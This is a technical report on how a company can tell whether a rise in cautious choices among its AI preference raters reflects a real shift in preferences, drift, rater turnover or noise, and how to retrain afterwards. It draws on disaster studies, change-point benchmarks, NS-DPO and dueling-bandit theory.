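Studies of natural disasters provide some of the best evidence on whether events change preferences, because a few long-running surveys happened to question the same people before and after a disaster. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) used a Japanese survey that asked 3,221 people in 226 municipalities about risk one or two months before the March 2011 earthquake and again 10 to 11 months after it. Each person said at which of eight prices they would buy a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen. The study used the answers to calculate an index of risk aversion, from 0 for someone willing to pay the ticket's expected value to almost 1 for someone willing to pay almost nothing.

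Hanaoka and colleagues compared changes in the index between places that the earthquake shook to different degrees. The lightly shaken places serve as the comparison group, like the cooking pair. In the full sample, they found no systematic relation between shaking and the change in risk aversion. Among men, however, risk aversion fell as the intensity of the shaking rose above about 4 on the Japanese scale. Each further increase of two units, which is roughly a tenfold increase in ground acceleration, lowered the men's index by 0.06. That is 8% of their average before the earthquake and about half the original gap between men and women. Men in badly shaken places also began to gamble more. The estimates for women sometimes had the opposite sign but were not robust.

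Hanaoka and colleagues' result for men depended on having repeated answers from the same people. When they used only the survey from after the earthquake, the effect disappeared. Risk-averse people had tended to live in places with a lower predicted risk of earthquakes, so comparing places after the event mixed this older difference with any change. Even with repeated answers, the study could not use the same measure to check for an earlier trend, because the lottery question had changed in 2011, although a different question in 2009 and 2010 showed no systematic change. A reaction shared by the whole country would also cancel out of the comparison.

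According to the later version by Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), the effect on men was almost the same size five years after the earthquake.

A similar study in Vietnam found a shift in the opposite direction. Kiely and Sugastti (2026), in *The Impact of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences*, followed 572 heads of rural households who had rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 in 2008, before Typhoon Ketsana struck in September 2009. For each standard deviation of extra rainfall during the storm, people became more risk averse by 0.11 standard deviations in 2010 (about a third of a point on the scale) and 0.14 in 2013. Respondents in wetter places also expected more storms at first, but that expectation faded while the change in risk aversion lasted. Kiely and Sugastti attribute the change more to pessimism about future well-being than to the expectation of more storms.

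The two studies measured risk preferences differently, and the Vietnamese sample covers only about a quarter of the original households, mainly because in the others the same person had not answered in every wave. These differences may explain some of the conflict between the results, but findings in the wider literature conflict too. Kiely and Sugastti note that disasters tend to make people more tolerant of risk in richer countries and less tolerant in poorer ones, with at least one exception.

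Studies also disagree on how long the effects last. Thamarapani and Rockmore (2020), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found effects that differed by gender one year after a 2006 earthquake in Indonesia and had disappeared within eight years. People who fled Hurricane Katrina were more tolerant of risk shortly afterwards but somewhat more risk averse a year later, according to earlier work reviewed in *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*. *The Effects of the Passage of Time from the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* reports that ratings of anxiety about earthquakes in Japan rose between 2008 and 2012 and were almost back to their old level by 2015.

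A company therefore cannot rely on a general rule for the direction or duration of a reaction. It should test for changes in both directions unless it has specific reasons to expect a particular direction. A news story will probably have a much smaller effect than an earthquake. Bertoli and colleagues warn that asking the same people twice can make a change look smaller than it was, because some repeat their earlier answers. If 30% of the company's raters did so, a ten-point shift would appear as seven points.

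### Events that coincide

Suppose the company also introduced a new interface on the weekend of the story. The company can still measure the interface's effect by randomly assigning later comparisons to the old or new version. If raters choose caution 57% of the time with the old version and 60% with the new, the interface accounts for about three of the ten points. With 2,000 independent comparisons on each version, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points. Attributing three points to the interface assumes that it had the same effect in week 21 as in the later test.

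A new rater contract is harder to reverse. Paying by the comparison instead of by the hour may make raters hurry, and the company probably cannot bring back the old terms for a test. But if vendors changed their contracts on different dates, raters still on the old contract in week 21 show the effect of the story alone, and raters whose contract changed in week 30 show the effect of the contract. A company that expects a contract change can stagger it in case an unexpected event falls on the same date.

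Sometimes the event also causes a change in the rating guidelines. The company might read the story and immediately tell raters to penalise risky medical advice. Ratings would then become more cautious because of the story, but raters may just be following instructions. Keeping some raters on the old guidelines for a few weeks would show whether their own preferences had changed too.

To separate the effects of two news stories from the same week, the company has to find raters or questions that only one of them could have affected. A story that appeared in only one country should have little effect elsewhere, and a story about medical advice should affect medical questions more than legal ones. Differences in exposure can also help, as differences in shaking did in Japan, provided that people with more exposure were not already changing for other reasons. If both stories reached the same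 people and concerned the same subject, the company can estimate only their joint effect.

When something else changed at the same time as the event, the best remedy is to study more events of the same type. Muñoz and colleagues recommend studying several, to average out what was specific to each. If caution on medical questions rises after four separate stories about bad medical advice, and the interface changed at only one of those dates, the interface change cannot explain the other three rises.

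## Testing the procedure on data with known causes

The company now has a check for each rival explanation, but it doesn't know how often the whole chain of checks gives the right answer. It can't find out from its own data, because nobody knows what moved the cautious share. In simulated data, the analyst knows the cause because they chose it. In the published simulations described earlier, researchers mostly planted changes and counted how many a method found, which tests only detection. To test attribution, the company has to simulate drift, turnover and noise as well as shifts, run the full analysis on every dataset, and compare the reported cause with the true one.

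### A simulation with four causes

In this design, 20 raters each make 20 comparisons a week for 40 weeks. Fifteen are on ordinary questions, where a rater with no leaning is evenly split. The other five are on anchor pairs, one comparison each, for which that rater's cautious share is 95%, 80%, 50%, 45% or 20%. The cautious reply is the longer one everywhere except in the 80% and 50% anchor pairs. When rater $r$ judges pair $k$ carefully in week $t$, the log-odds of choosing caution are

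$$a_r + d_k + \delta_t.$$

The leanings $a_r$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.7, so two answers by the same rater correlate at about 0.1. The term $d_k$ is the pair's own log-odds, and $\delta_t$ is any movement in preferences. In a careless answer, the rater picks the longer reply.

| Condition | What changes | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | No cause |
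| Shift | $\delta_t$ goes from 0 to 0.44 in week 21 | Shift |
| Ramp | $\delta_t$ rises from 0 to 0.44 in 39 equal weekly steps | Drift |
| Turnover | 15 raters leave after week 20, and their replacements' leanings average 0.59 | Turnover |
| Noise | From week 21, each answer has a 20% chance of being careless | Noise |
| Hidden shift | The same shift, but 15 raters leave and their replacements average −0.59 | Shift and turnover |
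| Everyone replaced | All 20 raters leave after week 20, and their replacements average 0.44 | Cannot tell |

Each of the four causes raises the share on ordinary questions from 50% to 60%, so the total alone can't be used to identify the cause. The shift is 0.44 instead of 0.405 because differences between raters shrink its effect on the total. In the hidden-shift condition, the total stays at 50%. Six other conditions combine the causes in pairs at half strength: 0.22 for a shift or ramp, 0.29 for the replacements' average, and a 10% chance of carelessness.

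The analyst fits one model to all the answers, with a term for each pair, a straight-line trend, a step in week 21, and a chance of picking the longer reply that can change in week 21. Raters have random effects with separate averages for those who left, stayed and joined. The analyst converts each estimate into percentage points on the ordinary questions, and reports a cause when its effect is at least three points in either direction and a 95% interval, calculated with answers grouped by rater, excludes zero. If the interval for the step contains both 0 and 10 points, the analyst reports the result as inconclusive. That rule needs care in the last condition, where no data can separate the step from the change of raters. Regression software often drops one of two inseparable terms and estimates the other, which would make an arbitrary answer look certain.

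*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) recommends choosing the number of repetitions based on how much error it leaves in the results. The standard error of a proportion $p$ estimated from $R$ datasets is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/R}$ (*A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials*, 2025). With 1,000 datasets per condition, this is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the 13 conditions require 13,000 datasets in total.

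The results go in a table with one row per true condition and one column per possible cause. Each cell gives the percentage of datasets in which the procedure reported that cause. A final column should give the percentage in which the whole report was correct. The most important cells are those where the procedure reported a shift when there was none.

To judge how far to trust a reported shift, the company needs to know how common each cause is as well as these percentages. Suppose the procedure reports a shift in 80% of the datasets that contain one and in 10% of those with only turnover. If turnover alone is four times as common as real shifts in the company's projects, a third of the reported shifts will be false.

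The test is also too easy if the analysis assumes exactly the model that generated the data. *Tidy simulation* (2025) lists the factors that vary between conditions among the most important things to present. The company should at least vary the correlation, the number of raters who stay and the size of the change. In some runs, it should search for the date instead of supplying it. It should also simulate data that violate the model's assumptions, for instance with drift that levels off or a shift that affects only a quarter of the raters. Some raters could be noisy throughout, like those participants in Keswani and colleagues' study whose answers were unstable although the models of their preferences changed very little.

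### How many comparisons a five-point change needs

Before simulating anything, the company can work out roughly how much data a given change requires. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a move from 50% to 55% at a known date, testing at the 5% level. If answers are independent, the number of comparisons on each side is

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570,$$

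where 1.96 is the threshold for the test in standard errors and 0.84 supplies the 80% power. That is about four weeks of data before the event and four after it. Using the exact variance at 55% lowers the answer by less than 1%.

Now suppose each rater makes 50 comparisons, answers by the same rater correlate at 0.05, and different people work before and after the event. The variance grows by a factor of $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, so the company needs about 5,400 comparisons from 108 raters on each side of the event. The table repeats the calculation for other workloads. Its last column gives the chance that an analyst who treats all the answers as independent will detect a change when there is none.

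| Comparisons per rater | Raters needed on each side | Comparisons needed on each side | False alarms if the analyst ignores the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 5% |
| 10 | 228 | 2,280 | 10% |
| 20 | 153 | 3,060 | 16% |
| 50 | 108 | 5,400 | 29% |
| 200 | 86 | 17,200 | 55% |

The false alarms arise because two groups of raters nearly always differ a little in their average leaning. With 50 comparisons per rater, the true standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3.45} = 1.86$ times the one the analyst calculates, so an apparent 1.96 standard errors is really 1.06. Collecting more answers from the same people makes this worse, because the difference between the groups becomes easier to detect and the analyst mistakes it for an effect of the event. Extra answers per person also eventually stop adding power, and the company needs at least 79 raters on each side however many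 comparisons each one makes.

Keeping the same raters greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. If every rater works both before and after the change and all react to it alike, their individual leanings cancel and about 1,490 comparisons on each side are enough, which 30 raters can supply.

The company should estimate the correlation from its own quiet weeks. A correlation of 0.05 means that the share of cautious choices has a standard deviation of about 11 points across raters, which seems plausible. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of pairs in which an annotator chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%, though the annotators also differed in how often they called a tie. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model, describes evaluations of 800 samples with an average of 65 annotators, or about 12 samples each. If each sample gets one judgment and the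 correlation is 0.05, two such evaluations with different annotators could reliably detect a change of about nine points but would often miss a five-point shift.

### Calibrating on quiet periods

These formulas account for correlation within raters but for no other complication. A more direct check is to run the whole procedure on weeks when no event happened and count its alarms, although preferences may still shift in those weeks. In the simulated populations of language-model agents in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), average opinion moved on some topics without any campaign. On the MMR vaccine, this movement accounted for about two fifths of the raw change when two campaigns competed. A comparison that ignored it would have attributed it to one of the campaigns.

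Twenty quiet weeks are too few for a simple count. If the procedure raises no alarm in any of them, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14% a week. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 weeks. The company can instead build many artificial quiet series by resampling the one it has:

1. Cut the quiet period into blocks of four consecutive weeks and draw ten blocks with replacement, which makes a 40-week series.
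2. Draw 20 raters with replacement, and treat two copies of the same rater as different people. Include each answer once for every combination of its rater's draws and its block's draws.
3. Run the full procedure on the result and record the strongest evidence for a change, in standard errors.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and set the threshold that only 5% of the series exceed.

Drawing whole raters preserves the correlation between each person's answers, but drawing whole weeks is also needed to preserve shifts that affect everyone at once, such as those caused by a batch of unusual questions. The joins between blocks destroy any drift that lasts longer than four weeks, so the threshold does not protect against slow drift. If raters come and go during the quiet period, the joins also create artificial sudden turnover, and the threshold will be too high.

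Resampling whole people can give a noticeably wider interval than treating their events as independent. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate six of their preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. Several preferences moved by a large amount after 17.5% of 470 events, with a 95% interval of 13.2% to 21.9% when the analysis resampled participants. Treating the events as independent would give an interval of about 14.1% to 20.9%, which is a fifth narrower, even though each person contributed only three events on average.

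Resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few raters. If the estimate of the shift comes from five continuing raters, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 85% of the time, even if the raters' individual changes follow a normal distribution. With five raters, the company should use the wider limits of the t-distribution, 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96.

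### Testing many pairs at once

Suppose the company tests 100 kinds of question separately, each at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, it should expect five false alarms. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but detecting a five-point change on one kind of question then requires about 3,740 independent comparisons on each side.

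The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. The analyst sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.0005 times its position in the list, and accepts the changes with that p-value or a smaller one. For example, if the tenth smallest is 0.004, the limit is 0.005, so the analyst accepts changes in at least ten kinds of question. When the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted changes will be false on average. The procedure suits a company that wants a list of questions to investigate. If the company would retrain a model after a single alarm, the stricter correction is a better fit.

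Tests that share raters are not independent. To account for this, the company can record the largest change among all 100 kinds of question in each artificial quiet series and use the 95th percentile of these maximums as the threshold. None of these corrections identifies the cause of a change. If a vendor replaces its raters, dozens of questions may pass the strictest test together, and their agreement will look like strong evidence of a shift in preferences.

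### Breaks marked by people

Simulations are only as realistic as the model behind them. Another option is to have people mark the breaks in real series and treat their marks as the truth. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (Van den Burg, 2020) compares 14 algorithms on 37 series from various fields, each marked by five annotators. Two studies from 2026 apply this approach to measurements of software speed, where a break may mean that a code change has slowed a program.

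*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) reports on 174 series marked by 11 engineers. When each engineer's marks were compared with those of the others, the average F1 score was 0.76. Agreement was lower on series that the engineers found difficult. Of all the marks, 22% were supported by no other annotator, and only 24% were agreed on by everyone who annotated the series.

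Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, used 1,154 series from three large systems. Five people from a pool of 14 experts marked each series. The average F1 was higher, at 0.87. Yet at least one person marked 5,815 distinct breaks, at least two people marked only 3,286 of them (43.5% fewer), and all five marked 618.

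The high scores are compatible with the low counts partly because the precision half of the F1 score counts a mark as correct if any of the other four annotators put a break within five measurements of it. Many series also had few or no breaks, which made perfect agreement easy. Annotators mostly agreed on clear breaks, but the total number of breaks depends heavily on how many people have to agree, so a method's false-alarm rate depends on that choice too. Costa and colleagues warn that agreement does not confirm a real slowdown, so their ranking favours methods that mark the same breaks people do.

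The rankings did not carry over even between the two studies. With default settings, binary segmentation had the best overall F1 in the study by Costa and colleagues. On the Mozilla data it scored 0.675, while the simple before-and-after test that Mozilla already used scored 0.706. Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. In the study by Costa and colleagues, the average F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.90 when each series was given the settings that best matched its marks, but choosing those settings requires already having the marks.

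Three practices are useful for preference data: asking several people to mark each series, keeping their disagreements, and tuning methods on data like one's own. The numerical settings transfer poorly. Costa and colleagues excluded series with fewer than 50 measurements, so the company's 40 weekly shares would not have qualified. A tolerance of five measurements would be five weeks on the company's chart, and a break anywhere from week 16 to week 26 would count as finding the jump. This tolerance was too loose even for software. Besbes and colleagues report that Mozilla reduced it to one measurement when it began to integrate the methods, because five covered a full day of tests.

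When Mozilla's system suspects a slowdown, it goes back and tests the versions in between, several times each, until it finds the change responsible. A more basic difference is that the company can't go back and ask its raters what they preferred in week 20. People who mark a chart of weekly shares can all agree on a break in week 21 without knowing what caused it.

### No benchmark for shift against turnover

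No published benchmark appears to score methods on distinguishing a shift in users' preferences from turnover among the users. *HorizonBench* comes closest, with conversations from simulated users whose preferences change after known life events, but it tests whether language models detect that a user's preference is out of date. Every change has the same kind of cause, and users are never replaced, so the data contain no turnover.

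Its human data are more relevant to the company, since 87% of the 160 participants worked in data annotation or AI training. Li, Paranjape and colleagues treated an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings rose or fell by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Ratings could move this much without the event causing it. If 13% of ratings moved that far through noise alone, independently of each other, about 18% of events would meet the definition. Participants also reported which planned events were cancelled or postponed, but the researchers left these out of the analysis. Comparing these events with those that took place would give an estimate of the noise, although the people whose plans fell through may differ from the others.

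A shortage of suitable data may explain why nobody has built this benchmark. Jha was able to compare pools of raters in only two of four public collections. In one of the others, each conversation was rated by a single participant, and the other was published without a record of who gave each answer.

The dataset with both crowdworkers and experts could supply part of a benchmark. An analyst could put its 10,461 comparisons in random order, divide them into 40 artificial weeks, and use only crowdworkers' answers for the first 20. From week 21, experts' answers would replace those of three quarters of the crowdworkers. The mix of replies being compared would stay the same and nobody would have changed their mind, so any shift in preferences that a procedure reported would be an error. Crowdworkers and experts barely differed in overall win rates, so the analyst would need to find a type of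 question on which they disagree more. The test would cover only false shifts, so the analyst would still need a simulation to check whether the procedure detects real ones.

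## Deciding what to train on after a shift

After the diagnosis, the company must decide how to use the 8,000 comparisons from before week 21 to train its next model. It can keep them all, discard them, give older comparisons less weight, or model the two periods separately. The right choice depends on what caused the rise and on whose preferences the model should follow.

### Keeping, cutting and discounting

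The table shows the cautious share a model would learn under the first three options, next to the share it should learn for use after week 40. In the last column, the weight of each comparison falls by 10% for every week of age.

| What happened | Right share | Keep all | Discard data from before the change | Discount by 10% a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting shift in week 21 | 60% | 55% | 60% | 58.9% |
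| Steady drift from 50% to 60%, discarding the first 20 weeks | 60% | 55% | 57.6% | 57.8% |
| Reaction in weeks 37–40 that then fades | 50% | 51% | 60% | 53.5% |
| Turnover in week 21, with users who resemble the first raters | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58.9% |
| Careless answers from week 21 that favour caution | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58.9% |

Favouring recent data helps in the first two rows and hurts in the other three. After rater turnover, it gives the new raters most of the influence, although nobody has changed their mind. After a temporary reaction, it trains the model on a mood that has passed.

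Even after a lasting shift, discarding the old data can be a mistake, because an estimate from a few new comparisons is noisy. With $n_0$ independent comparisons before the change, $n_1$ after it and a true jump of $\delta$ in the share, discarding gives a smaller expected squared error than pooling when

$$\delta^2 > p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right).$$

Discarding the old data is better only if the jump exceeds one standard error of the difference between the periods. One week after the event, this threshold is 2.6 points, so the company should discard the old data after a ten-point jump but keep them after a two-point jump. A week later, the threshold is 1.9 points, so discarding is slightly better even after the two-point jump.

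A real training set also covers much more than caution. The old comparisons show that raters prefer correct and clear replies, which a news story about medical advice has probably not changed. The company can keep that information by modelling the periods separately only where they differ:

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,s_t\,c(x,y).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to question $x$, $c(x,y)$ measures how cautious the reply is, and $s_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. All 16,000 comparisons help estimate $r$, and the difference between the periods determines $b$. The company can then set $s_t$ to 1 when it uses the model, or back to 0 if the reaction fades, without collecting new data. The model assumes that the event changed only the value of caution. If raters also began to care more about sources, the estimate of $b$ would include part of that change.

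### Matching the choice to the cause

After a lasting shift, the company should discard the old data or model the periods separately. Drift has no date at which to cut, so a gradual discount suits it better. If the share rises by a quarter of a point a week, a discount of about 28% a week gives the best estimate of the current share, with a typical error of 1.2 points. With only 40 comparisons a week, the best discount is about 15%, because the company needs more weeks to average out the sampling noise. (A random-walk filter with a gain of 0.18 applies a discount of 18% a week.)

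If the reaction is temporary, the company can instead exclude the affected weeks or give them their own term, and keep everything else. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may later regret what they wanted in the moment, and proposes judging outcomes by the preferences they hold at a later date. The company could apply this idea by showing raters the same pairs a month after the news story and training on the second answers. The result would still depend on how long the company waits, and the paper acknowledges that its criterion is relative to the time of evaluation.

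If the shift came from rater turnover, the company should weight each group of raters by its share of the intended users, regardless of when the group answered. If half the users resemble the 40% group and half the 70% group, the right figure is 55%. Pooling all 40 weeks gives the same figure only because each group happened to provide half the answers.

Rater noise requires modeling the errors or removing careless answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when preferences change legitimately, and using training methods that tolerate noisy labels when they change at random.

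The company should first use anchor items to correct thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Chen and colleagues warn that absolute labels like these reflect different standards in different periods.

The diagnosis will often be uncertain. Suppose the company gives a 70% chance to a lasting shift and a 30% chance to turnover or noise that leaves the right share at 50%. Pooling is wrong by five points in either case. Discarding the old data is right in the first case and wrong by ten points in the second. If the company judges each option by its average squared error, pooling scores 25 and discarding scores 30, so discarding is better only when the chance of a lasting shift exceeds 75%. Giving the old data a weight of 30% and the new data 70% produces a share of 57% and an average squared error of 21, lower than either alternative.

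### A discount inside preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and treats a reply as having a high reward if training has made that reply more probable than it was under the reference model. For a question $x$ where raters preferred reply $a$ to reply $a'$, the difference in reward is

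$$h = \tau\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \tau\ln\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. Putting $h$ into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the rater's choice, and training raises that probability over the whole dataset.

Ordinary DPO counts every comparison equally. The non-stationary version, NS-DPO, first appeared in 2024, and Son and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It multiplies each comparison's loss by a discount $\gamma$ raised to the power of its age:

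$$\sum_i -\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-h_i}}.$$

Here $T$ is the current time step and $t_i$ is the time step of comparison $i$, so the newest data have a weight of 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in 13.5 steps. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

The theory doesn't specify how preferences change, only how much. It describes them with $d$ parameters $\theta_t$ and assumes a known limit $B_T$ on their total movement,

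$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert \le B_T.$$

A jump of 0.405 in one week uses the same amount of this budget as a rise of 0.405 spread over 39 weeks. Son and colleagues set the discount to $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. If the company treats the gap between its two replies as the only parameter, this gives $1-\sqrt{0.405/40} = 0.90$, the rate used in the table above. The company therefore doesn't have to tell a shift from drift before applying a discount. If it knows the date of a shift, however, discounting the old data is less accurate than discarding it. Discarding gives 60% with a standard error of 0.55 points, while discounting gives 58.9% with a standard error of 0.57 points.

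The main theorem limits the regret, which is the expected reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best model for current preferences. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}.$$

If the total change stays the same, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for fixed preferences have a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so they need only four times as many. Son and colleagues' rate of $n^{-1/4}$ matches that of a method for noisy labels, though they conclude that it matches the rate of methods for fixed preferences.

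The theorem assumes that every time step contributes a similar number of comparisons, so $n$ grows with the length of collection. If preferences drift at a constant pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the limit rises as $n^{1/4}$. The limit therefore falls as $n$ grows only if the drift slows down or stops. The proof covers only models that are linear in fixed features, not the full training of a language model.

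Nobody knows $B_T$ in advance, so the company could try several discounts and keep the one that best predicts recent comparisons from raters left out of training. Leaving those raters out would guard against choosing a discount that suits only particular raters, but the recent comparisons might still reflect a temporary reaction.

### Experiments with simulated shifts

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat language model on comparisons spread over 100 time steps, then tested it on new comparisons labelled with the preferences of step 101. Reward accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the preferred reply the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%.

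| Data | Simulated change | Result for NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | American answers gradually give way to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with several replies | One reward model labels the pairs before step 51, 66 or 81, and another labels them from then on | Above 50% throughout, with a growing lead as the change comes later |
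| Conversations about harmful requests | Labels switch from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety | A growing lead as the change comes later |
| The same conversations | The two scores blend gradually | More than 10 points above ordinary DPO |

In the experiments with abrupt switches, the lead reached 20 points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels. When the switch comes at step 81, only 20% of the training data have the new labels, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old ones. A discount of 0.95 gives the data after the switch about 65% of the total weight, which is enough for the model to mostly learn the new labels instead.

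The shifts in these experiments were much larger than the company's. The two reward models disagreed on 50% to 100% of the UltraFeedback training pairs, while the company's rise from 50% to 60% could come from a change in only one answer in ten. Son and colleagues report that ordinary DPO did as well as their method when 70% or fewer of the labels changed, so these experiments give no reason to expect a large benefit from discounting after a modest shift in opinion.

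The discount for the abrupt switch between helpfulness and safety came from the true change point $t_{cp}$:

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{\ln 100}{100-t_{cp}}.$$

This reduces the weight of a comparison from the time of the switch to about 1% or less, so the method almost discards the old data at exactly the right date. A company would have to estimate that date first and could get it wrong. The survey and UltraFeedback experiments are a fairer test because they used 0.95 regardless of when the switch happened.

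(The printed formula for the gradual blend runs backwards. The labels would jump to safety at step 33, return gradually to helpfulness, and jump to safety again at step 66. This is probably a misprint.)

The survey experiment also shows why a good score isn't enough to decide what to train on. It creates turnover by replacing American respondents with German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and counts agreement with the later respondents as success. A company that still serves Americans would be worse off using the model that scores higher on this test.

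Son and colleagues tried two of the alternatives to discounting. The first added the time step to the prompt in DPO, which could in principle let the model learn each period's preferences separately, but it did little better than ordinary DPO. The second discarded all but the most recent steps. They compared this sliding window with the discount on a small synthetic problem where preferences were constant for 33 steps, changed over the next 33, and were then constant again. A 33-step window eventually reached similar accuracy but needed more training. The discount was also less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

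When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Son and colleagues infer that discounting is safe even if nobody knows whether preferences have changed, which seems too general. Over 100 steps, a discount of 0.95 per step leaves an estimate about as precise as one from 38 equally weighted steps. This loss of precision may not matter with 10,000 training pairs, but it could with a few hundred.

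### Later methods and real choices

No published study appears to have tested discounted preference training on real, dated human votes. The closest evidence comes from the kidney study. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices from one session and tested it on later sessions. In the group whose repeated answers and fitted models were both unstable (153 people), the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training for three of the four sessions used. Random answers alone would keep the error rate high without making it rise, so something about these people's choices probably changed. The study did not test whether discounting would reduce the errors.

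Chatbot Arena's votes are dated, but the public records lack other information that such a test would need. The log that Chen and colleagues used has no text, so it cannot train a language model. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) used Arena data with timestamps but no voter identities, so any change could be due to different people voting.

Some later methods address change over other time scales. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), for example, gives recent turns of a conversation more weight than earlier ones during preference training. The paper calls its framework the first to integrate temporal decay directly into this kind of training, although NS-DPO had already discounted data by age.

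Other work trains an existing model further on new preferences, which takes less compute than starting again. The usual worry is that the model will lose what it learned before. *LifeAlign* (2025) tries to prevent this by storing and consolidating earlier preferences, and tests this on six datasets in sequence. The datasets cover different goals, such as following instructions and giving truthful answers, rather than the same goal at different dates. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on one objective after another and found that the second round's updates were mostly close to perpendicular to the first objective, so they did little to reverse it directly.

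That finding is less reassuring for the company, whose old and new comparisons disagree about the same pairs, so a model that learns the new answers has to unlearn the old ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of this field, argues that the main problem with changing targets is conflict between preferences, and that developers have to decide which values to preserve and which to update. It also raises the question of whether high-level safety rules should override later preferences. A company might reasonably train on a shift towards caution at once but review a shift towards riskier advice first.

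### Choosing replies while preferences change

If the company keeps collecting votes, its choice of which replies to show affects what it can learn. Theorists model this as a dueling bandit problem. In each of $T$ rounds, a system picks two of $K$ options and observes which one a user prefers. An option's regret is the probability that the current best option beats it, minus one half. Dynamic regret is the average regret of the two options shown in each round, summed over all rounds.

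Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved two limits on this total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

$$\sqrt{SKT} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}.$$

$S$ is the number of stretches with constant preferences, and $V_T$ is the sum of the largest change in any pair's win probability at each step. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case. The company's jump has two stretches and a total variation of 0.1, so with 16,000 rounds the formulas give 253 and 371. If the rise came in 39 weekly steps instead, there would be 40 stretches but the same variation, and the formulas would give 1,131 and 371. The first limit is therefore tighter for abrupt changes and the second for drift. Because the formulas omit constants, these figures are not predictions of the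 company's actual regret.

Their algorithm gives more weight to options that win, but after every round it also adds a small fraction of the total weight to each option, so that a losing option can recover quickly if preferences change. Its settings depend on $S$, and if $S$ is unknown, the first limit rises to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is three times as high when there are nine stretches.

*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removed the need to know the number of changes in advance. Its algorithm drops options that have done badly, brings them back for trial periods at random times, and restarts when no good options are left. Its regret depends only on how often the best option changes. The best option is the one that beats every other more than half the time. If the share of people who prefer the cautious reply rises from 55% to 65%, that does not count as a change, because the cautious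 reply was already the best option. A reward model would still need updating, since it has to predict how strongly people prefer caution.

They also define a significant shift, which occurs only when every option has accumulated substantial regret over some interval since the last such shift. This excludes brief changes. With two options, a reversal from 60–40 to 40–60 has to last about 200 rounds to count. Ideally, an algorithm's regret would depend only on the number of significant shifts, and the algorithm would not need to be given that number.

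In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) showed that such tracking is possible if the options have an order that meets two conditions at all times. If A ranks above B and B above C, A's margin over C must be at least the larger of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and at most their sum. Bradley-Terry preferences meet both conditions. The order can change from round to round.

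They also showed that having a best option in every round isn't enough. In their counterexample, a coin flip in each round decides between two sets of preferences. In one, A always beats C, and B is almost tied with both. In the other, C always beats A. B is safe throughout, so no shift is significant. But over many rounds every pair splits evenly, and no algorithm can tell which option is safe. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) instead scores options by a weighted average of their win rates, and reports that earlier limits on regret for such scores required knowing the amount of change.

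All these algorithms are designed to match the preferences of whoever is voting now. This suits a product that can adjust its replies daily, because users may want more caution during a temporary scare. But matching current votes doesn't correct for changes in who is voting, and a model that stays in use for a year should not necessarily be trained on the same votes.

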